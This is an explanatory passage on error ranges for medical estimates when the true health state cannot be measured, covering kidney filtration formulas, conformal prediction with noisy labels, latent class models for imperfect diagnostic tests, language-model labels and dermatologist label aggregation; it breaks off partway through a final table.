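# Error ranges for health estimates when the true state cannot be measured

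## What an error range means when the true health state cannot be measured

An error range is an interval or set of possible answers that accompanies an estimate and indicates how far off the estimate might be. Models in medicine often estimate a hidden state, a condition or quantity that nobody can measure directly in the patient. Sepsis, a life-threatening response of the body to infection, has no definitive test. Insulin sensitivity, the strength of the body's response to a given amount of insulin, has to be calculated from other measurements. One person's ten-year risk of a heart attack cannot be observed, because we can observe only whether the person has one.

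Anyone can check the range around a temperature forecast by counting how often it contained the temperature later recorded. When the true health state cannot be observed directly, researchers have to test a model against a reference standard, meaning a measurement, a diagnosis in the record or an expert verdict that stands in for the truth and has errors of its own. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. The diagnosis requires that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, but experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently, so the labels in a dataset depend on the conventions the labelers followed. Gitau argues that a model that agrees with 94% of such labels has matched a professional consensus 94% of the time, which does not mean it has classified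 94% of the cells correctly.

### Kidney filtration, which doctors can measure at a cost

Some health states are difficult but possible to measure, which lets researchers check how large the errors of a respected formula can be. One example is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute, in milliliters, scaled to a standard body surface area. Doctors can measure it by injecting a tracer such as iohexol and timing how quickly it disappears from the blood. Because that is slow and expensive, routine care relies on a formula that uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Some versions use cystatin C, a blood protein, instead of creatinine or alongside it.

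*Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR) from serum creatinine* (Fino, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 13,391 people from 26 studies, all of whom had their GFR measured with a tracer. The standard formulas give an estimate within 30% of the measured value for 80 to 90% of patients, but the range for a single person can still be wide. For a woman with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, the estimated average is 28.8, and the range for her measured value is 16.7 to 47.3. The bottom of that range is just above kidney failure, which starts below 15, and the top is in the milder part of moderate disease. Shafi and colleagues, whose study Healio (2022) reported, found a similarly wide range at a higher level of function. Among people with an estimate of 60, the median measured value was 59, but 95% of individual values would fall between 36 and 87.

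Fino and colleagues also give a range of 17.7 to 44.6 for the same woman's true filtration, whereas the range of 16.7 to 47.3 is for the result a tracer test would show. The tracer test has its own scatter, which the team estimated at about 12% of the true value from repeat measurements in two large trials, so the true value should vary less than the test result. Researchers can check the wider range by measuring more women with that creatinine level, but they can't check the narrower one this way because it depends on the 12% figure. A study of 40 patients put the scatter nearer 6%, and using that figure widens the range for true filtration to about 17 to 47, with no change in the data on creatinine or measured filtration. So even in this favorable case, the range for true filtration depends on an assumption about the reference standard.

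### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

The intervals that medical papers print are of several kinds, and readers easily take one for another.

A *confidence interval* gives a range for a fixed unknown, usually an average or a coefficient. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the fixed value. In the 2021 creatinine formula, filtration falls by about 1.2% for every 1% rise in creatinine above a threshold, and the 95% confidence interval for that coefficient runs from 1.189 to 1.211. The interval is narrow because the formula is based on data from thousands of people. It describes the average curve, so reading it as the error range for one patient's estimate would be badly misleading.

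A *prediction interval* gives a range for the next observation, such as the tracer result of the next woman with a creatinine of 2.0. Once the average curve is well known, a larger study barely narrows the interval, because people with the same creatinine really differ in filtration.

A *credible interval* gives a range where the hidden value probably lies, which is what most patients would want to know. The analyst starts with a prior, the probability of each possible value before seeing the patient's data, and uses the data to update it to the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability. Suppose patients of a certain type have values around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a test with an error standard deviation of 5 gives 40. The analyst weights the prior and the test result by the inverse squares of their standard deviations, so the test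 result gets four times the weight of the prior. The posterior centers on (4 × 40 + 50) / 5 = 42, with a 95% credible interval of about 33 to 51. If the prior had centered on 30, the posterior would have centered on 38, with an interval of about 29 to 47. The 95% probability is right only if the prior and the model of the test error are right.

### Coverage, calibration and ranking

Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. Ranges with a stated coverage of 90% should contain it for about 90 patients out of 100. Coverage below the stated level is more dangerous, but coverage above it is also a fault, because the ranges are then wider than necessary and hide differences that a doctor could have used. Coverage is an average across patients, so ranges that cover 95% of the typical four-fifths of patients and only 70% of the remaining fifth still have 90% coverage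 overall.

Calibration is the broader idea of agreement between stated probabilities or ranges and observed frequencies. Gitau describes a calibrated classifier as one that is correct in about 70% of the cases where it assigns 70% confidence to its answer. Checking either coverage or calibration requires true values. When the health state is hidden, researchers use reference-standard values instead, so the check measures agreement with the reference standard. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating patients whose hidden values they set themselves, but such a test cannot reveal an error that the simulation shares with the model.

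Another common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

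Statisticians also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as noise in a blood assay, and collecting more cases of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as too few patients resembling this one or a poorly chosen model, and better data or a better model can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating the two helps distinguish errors due to randomness from errors due to modeling choices.

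The kidney data show that chance and lack of knowledge are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. For patients in studies of chronic kidney disease, Fino and colleagues attribute about 20% of the leftover variance to noise in the tracer test, which is chance. Another 10 to 30% comes from differences between studies. This part is mostly lack of knowledge, because a doctor cannot know which study's patients their own patient most resembles. The remaining 55 to 65% comes from differences between patients within a study. In a formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex, this part is indistinguishable from chance, but some of it reflects muscle mass and diet, which could be recorded. Uncertainty that is aleatoric for one set of inputs can therefore become epistemic when another input is available.

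When the true health state cannot be measured, there is additional uncertainty about how far the reference standard is from that state, and a larger dataset does not reduce it. A model trained on a million labels may predict the next label very precisely, but if the labelers all err in the same direction, the model's estimates of the true state will err that way too.

### Building a range from past errors

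Conformal prediction sets the size of a range using the errors a model has made before. It has become popular in medical machine learning because it works with any model and assumes very little about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which works as follows for a numerical estimate and a 90% range.

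1. Divide the past cases into two groups and fit the model on one group only.
2. For every case in the other group, the calibration set, compute the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the recorded value.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With *n* errors, pick the one whose rank is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus the error picked in step 3.

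With 99 past errors, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the range extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 and the model predicts 52 for a new patient, the range is 38 to 66.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 old cases, the new error, still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the range contains the recorded value. This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a bad model has larger past errors and so gives wider ranges. With too few past cases the range becomes infinite. With eight, for example, the method needs the ninth smallest error, which does not exist. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives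 the formal proof.

The 90% is an average over patients and over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected, but a hospital collects one set and then uses it for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of colon tissue that a model sorted into nine types. They calibrated the same model repeatedly on small samples. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the samples produced ranges whose coverage was below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 cases. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With ten errors the rule selects the largest, so coverage is below 85% exactly when all ten fall among the smallest 85% of possible errors. The probability of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. More generally, coverage for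 one fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution around the target (*Extreme conformal prediction*). With 99 cases its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a hospital that aimed for 90% could easily end up at 87% or 93%, and would stay there until someone recalibrated.

### The guarantee covers the recorded label

Step 2 compares predictions with recorded values, so the guarantee applies to recorded values. In *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, for example, the formula for the guarantee uses the reference blood pressure reading. If the reference monitor read 10 mmHg too low in everybody and the 90% range was plus or minus 8 mmHg, the range would contain the monitor's reading in 90% of new patients but, with bell-shaped errors, the actual blood pressure in only about 34%. Any check against the same monitor would still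 show 90%. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states more generally that coverage for noisy labels does not extend to the true ones without further conditions.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error in the labels. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue that random errors spread out the recorded values, which makes the past errors larger and the ranges wider than the truth requires. In one test, they calibrated an image classifier on a single annotator's answers and checked it against the majority vote of about 50. Ranges meant to cover 90% of cases covered about 93%. They conclude that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels.

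Their own simulations show the limits of that advice. The ranges contained the true value too rarely when the added noise pushed all values upward or squeezed them toward the average. The same happened in a test that switched labels from the rarest class to the most common one. The team describes this pattern as not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may well mark a rare abnormality as normal.

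Random errors in the labels can also make ranges longer than they need to be. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, trained a network to estimate people's ages from hand images and from chest X-rays, then added random errors to the ages in the calibration set. Ranges meant to cover the correct age 90% of the time covered it in 94% of hand images and 96% of chest X-rays, and were 42% and 64% longer than ranges from clean labels. The team's correction, which removes the estimated effect of the noise, brought coverage back close to 90% and removed much of the extra length. It requires knowing or estimating how large the noise is, and it assumes that the noise is random. The researchers could confirm that the correction worked only because they had the correct ages. When the true health state cannot be measured, nobody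 has correct values to check against, and it is often unclear whether the labels err at random or all in one direction.

### Two methods that disagree

Without a reference standard, the natural approach is to compare two methods with each other. Suppose method A gives 40 for a patient and method B gives 46, and repeated readings on the same person have a standard deviation of 2 for A and 3 for B.

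If these are single readings, chance could plausibly explain the gap. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), about 3.6, so chance alone would produce a gap of 6 or more about one time in ten. If a nurse takes 16 readings with each method while the patient's condition holds steady, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 0.9. If those averages are still 40 and 46, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and at least one method has a bias, a persistent offset from the true value that repetition does not average away.

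The comparison does not show which method is biased. The standard formula for combining the two again weights each method by the inverse square of its spread, and gives 41.8 with a 95% range of 41.0 to 42.7. That range contains neither method's average, and it is narrower than the range from either method alone, even though the two contradict each other. The formula assumes that both methods are free of bias, but the data show that at least one is not. This is model misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the real process, and it usually makes the range too narrow.

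The pooled kidney formula uses one curve for everybody, but at a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, Fino and colleagues found an average filtration of 61.8 in studies of kidney patients and 77.7 in the other studies. They still defend the single curve, reasonably, because a doctor who orders a creatinine test often does not yet know whether the patient has kidney disease.

A bias that A and B share is a harder problem, because comparing them cannot reveal it. The following situations would all produce the same readings, however often the nurse repeated them.

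| If the true value is | Method A's bias is | Method B's bias is | Average readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | +6 | 40 and 46 |
| 43 | −3 | +3 | 40 and 46 |
| 46 | −6 | 0 | 40 and 46 |
| 55 | −15 | −9 | 40 and 46 |

The readings show that the two biases differ by 6, but the true value is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it. This can happen even when the model is correctly specified, whereas a misspecified model can give a single precise answer that is wrong. To narrow the possible values, the analyst needs information from outside the comparison, such as a reason to believe that one method has no bias or a limit on how large the biases could be.

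Repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. *Gold Standard GFR measurement and GFR estimation in pediatric oncology* cites a study in which repeated tracer measurements in the same patient varied by 6.7%, while repeated formula estimates varied by only 5.0 to 5.3%. The review still describes the formulas as rather inaccurate for individuals. Creatinine and cystatin C levels change slowly, so the formula gives a similar estimate each time, with a similar error.

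Tracer measurements also revealed a real case of shared bias in kidney medicine. In *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation based on creatinine and cystatin C*, Scandrett, Sitch and colleagues (2026) followed 875 English adults for three years and measured their filtration rate with a tracer at the start and end. All had joined because their formula-estimated rate was between 30 and 59, although 19% of them measured 60 or more at the start. Among the 139 patients whose disease progressed, the median fall in measured filtration was 16.4, while the eight formulas compared in the study gave median falls between 10.8 and 12.8. Someone who had only the formulas would have seen eight results within two units of one another and might have taken that agreement as confirmation.

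Part of that gap is an artifact of selection. The 139 patients qualified by their measured decline, so they include people whose tracer results happened to exaggerate the fall. The same selection should make the measured decline look too small in the 736 patients without progression, yet their median measured fall of 3.0 still exceeded the 2.0 to 2.7 estimated by the formulas. The shared bias therefore looks real, though smaller than the figures for the 139 suggest. As a result, the estimates identified only 45 to 54% of the patients who had progressed, depending on the formula. Scandrett and colleagues suggest that as kidneys fail, the body makes less creatinine and gets rid of more of it by other routes, so the blood level rises less than it should. But the formulas that use cystatin C alone also underestimated the decline, so creatinine cannot fully explain the bias.

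## Two imperfect tests and no definitive one

Comparing two measurements of one patient cannot reveal a bias that both share, however often a nurse repeats them. Accuracy is easier to estimate for tests that give a yes or no answer. If researchers give two such tests to everyone in two groups of people, the pattern of agreement can be enough to work out how accurate each test is, even though nobody learns who was sick. This method is called latent class analysis because it treats the sick and the healthy as two hidden (latent) classes and finds the mixture of the two that best reproduces the test results.

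Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, and prevalence is the share of a group who are sick.

The usual shortcut is to treat an established test as the truth, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the established test, A, has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, while a new test, B, has 0.80 and 0.90. At a screening site where 20% of people are sick, 22 in every 100 test positive on A, but four of them are healthy. Only 67% of the people who test positive on A also test positive on B, so a study that treated A as the truth would report B's sensitivity as 67% instead of 80%. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of both tests at once.

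### Six frequencies and six unknowns

The example also includes a specialist clinic where 60% of people are sick. Each person gets one of four pairs of results, and each pair occurs among both sick and healthy people. In the formulas, *p* is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity.

| A | B | Expected share | Screening site | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | *p*·SeA·SeB + (1−*p*)(1−SpA)(1−SpB) | 0.148 | 0.434 |
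| + | − | *p*·SeA(1−SeB) + (1−*p*)(1−SpA)SpB | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| − | + | *p*(1−SeA)SeB + (1−*p*)SpA(1−SpB) | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| − | − | *p*(1−SeA)(1−SeB) + (1−*p*)SpA·SpB | 0.688 | 0.354 |

The formulas multiply SeA by SeB because they assume conditional independence. This means that test B is no more or less likely to miss a sick person when test A has missed them, and no more or less likely to give a healthy person a false positive when A has done so. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists this as one of three assumptions of the Hui-Walter model. The others are that prevalence differs between the two populations and that each test has the same accuracy in both.

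The four shares at each site add up to 1, so each site gives three free numbers, six in all. The two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences make six unknowns. An analyst can recover them from the shares alone as follows.

1. Test A is positive in 22% of people at the screening site and 56% at the clinic. Only the prevalence differs between the sites, so the difference of 0.34 equals the difference in prevalence, *d*, times A's gap, meaning how much more often A is positive in sick people than in healthy ones. For test B, the corresponding difference is 0.28.
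2. If the two tests had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive in 0.22 × 0.24 = 0.0528 of people at the screening site. The actual share is 0.148, an excess of 0.0952. At the clinic the excess is 0.1428. Under conditional independence, each excess equals *p*(1−*p*) times the two gaps.
3. Multiplying the differences from step 1 gives 0.34 × 0.28 = 0.0952, which equals *d*² times the two gaps. Dividing the excesses by this number removes the gaps, so *p*(1−*p*) is 1 × *d*² at the screening site and 1.5 × *d*² at the clinic.
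4. Because the clinic's prevalence is the screening site's plus *d*, these two equations give *d*² = 0.16, so *d* is either 0.4 or −0.4.

With *d* = 0.4, the prevalences are 20% and 60%. A's gap is 0.34 / 0.4 = 0.85 and B's is 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.70. A's false-positive rate is 0.22 − 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.05, so its sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90. The same arithmetic recovers B's values.

With *d* = −0.4, the prevalences are 80% and 40%, A has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.10, and B has 0.10 and 0.20. This solution swaps the labels "sick" and "healthy" and reproduces all eight shares exactly, so no amount of data can rule it out. Hui and Walter exclude it by requiring that the established test be positive more often in sick people than in healthy people, which is reasonable for any test that doctors use.

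### Two skin tests for tuberculosis

Hui and Walter tried the method on the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Both expose the skin of the arm to tuberculin, an extract of tuberculosis bacteria, and count as positive if the hardened swelling after 48 hours exceeds a set size. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

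| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

They estimated from these counts alone that prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and gave a false positive in 0.7% of healthy people. For the Tine test, the figures were 3.1% and 1.6%. The four steps above give the same results.

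The team could check part of this against bacterial cultures. The sanatorium study had included 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, each with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Hui and Walter wrote that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the two tests in their own example depend on the same skin reaction. A patient whose immune system did not respond to tuberculin would probably test negative on both, and the model would count that patient as healthy. Because a culture does not depend on the skin reaction, it would have revealed a large group of such patients. The comparison cannot check the false-positive rates, because every patient in it had tuberculosis.

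The culture results also do not establish what the hidden class is. People who carry the infection without being ill often react to tuberculin too, so the 71.7% may be closer to the share who react to tuberculin than to the share with active disease.

The data were also unusually easy to analyze because the school district was almost free of the disease and the sanatorium was full of it. When Hui and Walter treated the Mantoux test as perfect and estimated the Tine test's false positive rate from the school district and its false negative rate from the sanatorium, they got 1.7% and 3.4%, nearly the same as the model's estimates. This shortcut works for populations like these, but the model is more useful when no such populations exist.

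### How many tests and populations are enough

With *R* tests in *S* populations, the data provide (2^*R* − 1) × *S* free frequencies, and the model has 2*R* + *S* unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, which evaluated four tests for a tapeworm, gives the condition for having at least as many frequencies as unknowns as *S* ≥ *R* / (2^(*R*−1) − 1).

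| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two tests, three populations | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Five tests, one population | 31 | 11 | 20 |

Two imperfect tests in one population are not enough to determine the prevalence or the tests' accuracy. The screening-site shares above are consistent with a prevalence of 20% and both tests being imperfect. They fit equally well if A is perfect, the prevalence is 22% and B's sensitivity is 67%, or if B is perfect, the prevalence is 24% and A's sensitivity is 62%.

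Three tests in one population give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. These are enough to estimate the unknowns but leave no extra data for testing the assumptions. The model will usually reproduce the data perfectly whether or not the errors are independent, so a perfect fit is not evidence that they are. The same is true of two tests in two populations.

Having enough frequencies is necessary for a single answer but does not guarantee one. If the two populations have the same prevalence, *d* is zero and the second population adds no information. Hui and Walter note that the equations can then have infinitely many solutions. If the prevalences are similar but unequal, there is one answer in theory, but its error range is very wide in practice.

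### When both tests miss the same patients

Suppose that tests A and B both look for antibodies, and that one sick person in five is too early in the illness to have made any. These patients respond to both tests just as healthy people do. If the true prevalences are 25% at the screening site and 75% at the clinic, the sick people whom the tests can detect make up 20% and 60% of the two groups. Everyone else tests like a healthy person, so the eight shares are exactly the same as before.

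Test A detects 90% of four-fifths of the sick and 5% of the rest, so its true sensitivity is 73%. Test B's is 66%. An analyst who assumes independence will again report 90% and 80%, because the model classifies the sick patients whom both tests miss as healthy and counts their negative results as correct.

| Share of the sick without antibodies | Prevalence, screening site | Prevalence, clinic | True sensitivity of A | True sensitivity of B |
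|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 22% | 67% | 81.5% | 73% |
| 20% | 25% | 75% | 73% | 66% |
| 40% | 33% | 100% | 56% | 52% |

Every row produces the same eight shares. The data rule out only values above 40%, which would require more than 100% of the people at the clinic to be sick.

Errors can also overlap only partly. If the overlap occurs only among sick people and is the same at both sites, the model overstates A's sensitivity by the excess share of sick people who test positive on both tests, divided by B's gap. In the 20% row, both tests are positive in 57.7% of sick people, whereas independence would give 0.73 × 0.66 = 48.2%. B's true gap is 0.56, so the model overstates A's sensitivity by 0.095 / 0.56 = 0.17, giving 90% instead of 73%. If antibodies from a related infection set off both tests in healthy people, the model overstates both specificities and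 the prevalence.

Adding tests helps only with some kinds of shared error. Four tests in one population give six spare frequencies, which can show that one pair of tests agrees too often. But even a hundred tests of the same kind would not find patients who respond to every test as healthy people do. A test that works on a different basis might find them, which is why the tuberculosis cultures were valuable.

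### Models that allow for shared errors

Statisticians have extended the Hui-Walter model to include correlated errors. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared such models on simulated patients, whose true state the researchers had set. Each simulated study applied five tests to 300 or 3,000 people, 20% of whom were sick. The tests detected 55 to 70% of cases in some simulations, as tests for tuberculosis might, and 86 to 92.5% in others. Their errors were independent, correlated in a regular pattern, or correlated irregularly, with some pairs of tests sharing many errors and others few.

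The team fitted three models. The independence model is the one described so far. The latent trait model gives each person one hidden score, such as the severity of the illness, that shifts the results of all five tests together. The multivariate probit, the most flexible model, estimates a separate correlation for every pair of tests. For each model, the team counted how often its 95% credible intervals contained the true sensitivity. The results below are for 3,000 people and tests of low sensitivity, and the ranges cover different choices of prior.

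| Pattern of shared errors | Independence model | Latent trait model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 15% | usually above 98% | 92–99% |
| Irregular | 29% | 53–69% | 88–99.6% |

The latent trait model did well on data with the pattern it assumes and badly on the irregular pattern. There, its typical error in sensitivity was 9 to 10 percentage points with 300 people and rose to about 11 with 3,000, because the larger sample made its estimate of the wrong structure more precise. With 3,000 people and the priors that suited the data best, the flexible model had a typical error of 3.5 to 4 points.

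This reliability comes with wide intervals. In the irregular case, the flexible model's best-performing version gave sensitivity intervals that averaged 23 percentage points wide, even with 3,000 people. Some versions also performed worse than the simple model when the errors were independent. Priors that forced all correlations to be positive lowered coverage to between 82 and 84%. The choice of model mattered less for the more sensitive tests in small samples, because almost every sick person tests positive on them whatever the correlations.

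The number of unknowns may be another reason for caution. For five tests, the flexible model has 31 unknowns: five sensitivities, five specificities, one prevalence and ten correlations in each of the two classes. Five tests in one population supply 31 free frequencies, so none are left over, whereas the independence model left 20. With four tests, the flexible model has 21 unknowns and only 15 frequencies. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the priors, which were favorable in this study. The researchers gave the models fairly accurate prior information about the reference test, and the best-performing priors suited the structure built into the data, in which that test shared few errors with the others. A hospital evaluating real tests would not know whether its priors were this good.

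Cerullo and colleagues recommend the flexible model as the safer default, partly because other researchers have warned that a wrong latent class model is often impossible to detect from the data. They advise choosing the correlations based on how the tests work. For COVID-19, PCR and rapid antigen tests both detect material from the virus and probably miss some of the same infections, while antibody tests measure the immune response. This advice seems right, but it makes the error range depend on a judgment about biology that the test results can't confirm.

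### Labels from language models

The same problem arises when researchers use large language models to classify documents without correct answers to check against. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) treat the labels from three or more language models as imperfect tests. Three yes-or-no labels again give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, and four or more allow a partial check. Egami and Shin exclude the mirror image as Hui and Walter did, by assuming that one chosen model labels documents yes more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

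Egami and Shin's main change is to the independence assumption. They let the error rates depend on measured features of the text, because long or ambiguous texts are likely to confuse every model at once, just as hard cases confuse human experts. The errors then have to be independent only among texts with the same features. This accounts for shared causes of error only when someone has measured them.

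Most users of such labels want to know how the hidden answer relates to something else, so the method also corrects the later analysis. It turns each label into a score that is right on average. If a model labels 90% of true cases and 5% of others as yes, a yes counts as (1 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1.12 and a no as −0.05 / 0.85 = −0.06. These scores average exactly 1 over true cases and 0 over the others. The full method combines scores from at least three models so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel.

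In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, with independent errors by construction, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. When the researchers instead treated the majority vote of the same three labels as the truth, the intervals contained the true value 1.8% of the time. With 15 labels, this rose to only 54%.

The more informative test used 1,412 real online complaints about Chinese officials. Experts had labeled all of them, so Egami and Shin could compare their intervals with the result from the expert labels. Coverage was 86%, compared with 15 to 57% for analyses that treated a single language model's labels as correct and 98% for a method that used 500 of the expert labels. One would expect coverage below 95% if the models shared some errors, although the study cannot establish the cause. Two of the three labels came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1,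 and Egami and Shin warn that models from one family are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### What the interval includes

An interval from a latent class model accounts for sampling error, the variation that would arise if researchers tested different people from the same populations. For the Mantoux test, the standard error gives a 95% range of about 95 to 98% around the estimated sensitivity of 96.6%. Sampling error can be large because the model estimates who is sick as well as how the tests perform. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of trial design for a cattle tuberculosis test, found that even 50,000 samples would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about 5 points.

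The interval does not account for the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong. In the antibody example, a larger sample would narrow the range around 90% for test A whether the true sensitivity was 90% or 73%. If it was 73%, the probability that the interval contained the true value would fall toward zero as the sample grew. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, on an infection of pigs, says the key caveat of the method is that the estimates depend on the chosen model, but notes that the international standards for validating animal tests now recommend the method.

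A more flexible model includes some of that uncertainty in the interval, but the interval is still valid only if the model's assumptions about the tests' errors are right. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2016) used five tests to estimate that 27% of 749 South African children in hospital with suspected tuberculosis had the disease, with a 95% credible interval of 21 to 35%. Three of the tests, culture, microscopy and a genetic test, detect the bacteria themselves, so a child with very few bacteria could test negative on all three. The number of such children included in the 27% depends on how the model relates these tests to each other and to the other two, a skin test and a chest X-ray.

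One remedy is to vary the assumption and report how much the answer changes. If doctors are confident that no more than 10% of sick people lack antibodies, the shares in the antibody example imply that test A's sensitivity is between 81.5% and 90%, before accounting for sampling error. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that applies this approach to language models. Their method allows the models' errors to depend on each other in any way, puts limits on how accurate each model can be, and reports the range of answers that remain possible.

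## Skin diagnoses on which dermatologists disagree

For many skin conditions, the reference standard comes from a panel of dermatologists looking at photographs, because doctors do not biopsy every rash. Panel members often disagree, and each may name several possible diagnoses. Latent class analysis helps little here because a full table of one dermatologist's error rates across 419 conditions would have more than 175,000 entries. Researchers need another rule for combining the opinions, and the rule they choose affects how accurate a model appears to be.

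Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues measured that effect in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023; published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025). Their dataset, which Google had used to develop skin classifiers, has 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with up to three photographs per case. At least three board-certified dermatologists reviewed each case, chose the conditions they thought possible and rated their confidence in each. Doctors use such ratings differently, so the researchers kept only how each dermatologist ranked the conditions.

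### From ranked lists to one label

The standard rule for combining dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses is inverse rank normalization. Each dermatologist's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and tied conditions split the points for their rank. Researchers add up each condition's points, divide by the total for all conditions so that the shares sum to 1, and take the condition with the largest share as the correct answer.

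| Reader | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | hemangioma | melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical nevus | |
| 3 | hemangioma | melanocytic nevus, melanoma, bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | melanoma | | |
| 6 | hemangioma | melanoma | melanocytic nevus |

Hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83 points. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33. These are 33% and 27% of the 8.67 total points, so the label is hemangioma, even though five of the six readers named melanoma and only four named hemangioma. The rule also gives more weight to hesitant readers. Reader 6 gave 1.83 points in total, while reader 5, who named only melanoma, gave 1.

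The single label leaves out both the doubt within each list and the disagreement between lists. In the standard test, a model gets full marks if the label is among its top three suggestions. For this lesion, a model that suggested hemangioma but not melanoma would score the same as one that suggested both.

### A distribution over diagnoses

Stutz and colleagues keep the shares, which they call plausibilities, and treat them as uncertain. They use a statistical model to draw many sets of plausibilities that are consistent with the lists.

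1. Draw one set of plausibilities for every case.
2. In each case, take the condition with the highest plausibility as the correct answer for this draw.
3. Count how often the model's top three suggestions include it.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The average is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, and the spread shows how much the score depends on which diagnoses are right.

A setting called reliability, which acts like a number of readers, controls how widely the draws vary. A high value makes the draws cluster around the original shares, and an infinite value gives the standard test. Nobody knows the right value, so the team tried several. They also compared two ways of drawing the plausibilities. One scatters them around the inverse-rank shares. The other, the Plackett-Luce model, assumes that each doctor builds a list by picking conditions one at a time, with more plausible conditions more likely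 to come first.

For the lesion with six readers, model A's suggestions were atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus, and model B's were hemangioma, melanocytic nevus and melanoma. Both sets count as correct under the standard test. In the draws, model A's suggestions included the top condition 52% of the time with the first method and 70% with the second. Model B's included it 99% of the time with the first method and 100% with the second.

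### Two models whose order flips

A hypothetical test with three readers and three lesions shows how the choice of rule can decide which model looks better. Each reader and each model diagnoses each lesion as either melanoma or nevus (a common mole).

| Lesion | Readers' votes | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 nevus | melanoma | nevus |
| 2 | 2 melanoma, 1 nevus | melanoma | nevus |
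| 3 | 2 nevus, 1 melanoma | nevus | melanoma |

Model X agrees with the majority on both disputed lesions but gets the clear one wrong. Model Y does the opposite.

| How the votes count | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 67% | 33% |
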